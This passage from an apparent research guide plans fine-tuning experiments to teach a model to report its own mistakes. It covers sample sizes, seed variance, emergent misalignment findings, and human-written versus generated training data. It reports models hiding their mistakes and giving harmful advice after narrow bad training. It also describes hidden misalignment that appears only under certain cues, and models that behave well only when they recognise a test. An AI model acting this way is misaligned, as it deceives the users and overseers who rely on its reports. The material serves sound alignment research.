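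### How many scenarios and training runs

Suppose the copy trained on neutral text hides its mistake in 15% of scenarios, and the copy trained on contractors' text does so in 10%. The number of scenarios each copy needs is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With rates of 0.15 and 0.10, n is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 scenarios per copy.

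The contractors' set and the generated set may differ by less than that, and telling 12% from 10% takes about 3,830 scenarios. Making five comparisons also increases the risk that one looks significant by chance. A stricter significance threshold of 1% for each comparison raises the 680 scenarios to about 1,020. Giving every copy the same scenarios usually helps, because the analysis can then allow for some scenarios being harder than others.

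The scenarios must be independent. Tice and colleagues put each question to their models in eight formats, which makes the result for that question less noisy but doesn't add new questions. The earlier formula for texts by the same writer also applies here. If a developer collects ten replies to each of 68 scenarios, and r, the correlation between replies to the same scenario, is 0.5, the 680 replies are equivalent to about 124 independent ones.

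Testing a model on thousands of scenarios doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small models five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of examples. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of them with one seed and 82% with another. A developer who trains only once on each dataset could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the data.

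If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of s points, detecting a difference of d points takes about 2 × 7.84 × s² / d² runs for each set. If s is 3 and d is 5, that is about six runs per set, or 36 for the whole experiment. A few more would be safer, because the developer also has to estimate s from these runs.

### Narrow data with broad effects

The main side effect to look for is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in many other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley's team discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

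An honesty dataset isn't meant to contain bad behaviour, but some could get in. A contractor might write a reply in which the assistant corrects a total without saying so, or a generating model might make an arithmetic error in thousands of replies. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's follow-up to earlier work, found that training on wrong advice in eight subjects led to misconduct on unrelated topics. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle errors, which reviewers are more likely to miss, caused slightly more misconduct than obvious ones.

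Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad data in training sets of 6,000 examples. Misconduct started to appear when about 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. Training a misaligned model further on correct code nearly eliminated the misconduct within 35 steps of four examples each. Correct health advice worked almost as well.

These results suggest that a few bad texts do little harm and that the harm is easy to repair, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the harm can be hidden. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

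The same thing happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when it was told to format its answers as Python code. Even training on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code didn't remove the behaviour completely. Wang and colleagues didn't use such cues in their main test, so some of the models they repaired may have kept the behaviour too.

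For the mistake-reporting brief, this means testing other values in settings that resemble the training text. For example, a bookkeeping client could ask the assistant to help hide income from the tax office.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. These results support the character-selection hypothesis. The pattern is also an early warning sign, since it became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before the tests detected any misconduct.

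*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues against the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Changing the format of the bad examples without changing their content, for instance from medical advice to code, cut the effect by 52.5% on average. The internal changes also differed. In one model, the directions associated with bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misconduct varies across questions, and that a model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions will produce it. A model might still learn characters that appear only in certain contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues suggest.

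A single misconduct score can also hide what changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They ran it on eight models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Control models trained on the same prompts with good replies showed almost no effect, so the bad replies were responsible. The researchers trained each model only once per dataset, so some of the finer differences may be chance.

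Domingues and colleagues also score whether each reply makes sense, because a model that has become confused can look malicious. Their test leaves out items on the same subject as the training data, which is right for measuring how far misconduct spreads. But a developer should test those subjects separately because of the hidden effects that Dubiński and colleagues found.

Data that teaches a harmless value can also have side effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), training for honesty or empathy made models refuse more harmful requests, while training for creativity lowered refusals more than training for violence or deception did. For the mistake-reporting brief, the developer should check whether the model refuses more or fewer harmful requests after training.

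### Human-written and generated text compared

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains models on equal amounts of human-written and generated text from the same brief, then compares the models' values. Several experiments come close, but none used text written to teach a value.

Fraser and colleagues made one of the closest comparisons. They took about 14,600 questions from Dolly, a public dataset with answers written by people, and trained a small Llama model either on those answers or on answers it had written itself. They repeated each run five times. The model trained on the human answers fulfilled many more of 440 unsafe requests. The model trained on its own answers became slightly safer at first, then slightly less safe than the original.

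The same harm occurred with the questions from Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, although Fraser and colleagues call them human-written too. The harm therefore seems to come from training on text unlike the model's own, whether a person or another model wrote it.

Wang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten human-written datasets of code, mathematics and general questions. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but these increased along with incoherent ones, and training on bad datasets gave only slightly and inconsistently worse results than training on good ones. Among models that stayed coherent, misalignment was below 1%. The "toxic persona" pattern was also only weakly active, so this was probably not the effect they had seen with generated bad advice. When GPT-4o rewrote four of the datasets, changing as little as possible, both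 misalignment and incoherence decreased. Many of the changes were hard to notice at a glance, which suggests that small differences in wording can matter even when the content stays the same.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared Dolly's human answers with answers to the same questions from 12 models. Schaffelder and Gatt trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on these answers and tested them with harmful requests. Training on either kind of answer weakened the models' safeguards. The models trained on human answers also wrote worse replies, while those trained on generated answers kept their quality, which could make their harmful replies more useful to an attacker. But the generated answers were about three times as long as the human ones, so length could explain some of the difference in quality.

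Human text did better in Schaffelder and Gatt's other test, in which the trained models chose between pairs of news summaries. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored its own summaries 0.26 higher than others, on a scale from 0 to 1. This preference fell to 0.19 after training on answers from one model, 0.16 after training on answers from several, and about zero after training on human answers. The model trained on human answers might have become fairer, or it might have become a worse judge, because it chose each source's summaries almost exactly half the time, as if choosing at random.

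The original model also strongly preferred machine-written summaries to human ones, by 0.56 on the same scale. This preference is a good reason to have people check the marking in any comparison of text written by contractors with generated text.

Whether people or a model wrote a dataset doesn't predict much about its effect by itself. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports toxicity scores, where lower is better, for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model after training on various public datasets. The score was 78.9 after Dolly and 5.2 after Open Assistant, both written by people. It was 89.3 after Self-instruct and 1.2 after GPT4-Alpaca, both generated by models. The datasets differ in subject and quality, which evidently mattered more than whether a person wrote them.

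One reason to test human text separately is that models may distrust generated documents used in earlier training stages. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that capable models will recognise generated stories about good AIs as fabricated, because nothing else in the training data refers to the stories, and will come to mistrust their creators. This speculation isn't based on an experiment. Documents written by contractors could raise the same suspicion if they described invented events.

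These results suggest adding a seventh copy to the experiment, trained on neutral text that a model writes. Suppose the copies hide mistakes at these invented rates:

| Author | Neutral text | Text written to the brief | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
| Model | 12% | 8% | 4 points |

A developer choosing a dataset should prefer the generated one, because the copy trained on it hides fewer mistakes. But this doesn't show that the model's texts taught honesty better, because the contractors' texts produced a larger improvement over their own neutral text. The unfamiliar wording of human replies may explain why the copy trained on them still hides more mistakes. The developer could have the model lightly rewrite the contractors' texts and test whether this keeps the improvement without any harm from unfamiliar wording. Confirming a one-point difference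 would take far more scenarios and training runs than the basic experiment.

### Signs of failure

The causes in this table are the first ones to investigate, and a result may have more than one.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text works as well as text written to the brief | The model benefited from practice at answering, or already had the behaviour | Harder scenarios, then a better brief |
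| Opposite text also makes the model report mistakes | The subject made mistakes more prominent to the model | Replies that explain why hiding a mistake is wrong |
| The model reports mistakes in bookkeeping but not with software tools | The situations were too narrow, or every example was a chat | More kinds of work, and some examples with tools |
| The model confesses to mistakes it hasn't made | Too few texts without a mistake | Two such texts in five instead of one |
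| The model says honesty matters but hides its own mistakes | It learned to describe the value without acting on it | Examples of the conduct itself |
| The effect disappears after later training | The later data contains replies with unreported errors | Removing those replies and mixing in some of the original texts |
| The model behaves well except in prompts that resemble the training text | Some of the accepted texts show bad conduct | Searching the dataset for them and training again from the base model |
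| Misaligned and incoherent replies increase together | The text is too unlike the model's own writing, or training was too intense | Light rewriting or gentler training |
| The model reports mistakes only in invented scenarios | It recognises the test | Replaying real conversations |
| Runs on the same data differ more than runs on different data | Too few training runs | More runs before buying more text |
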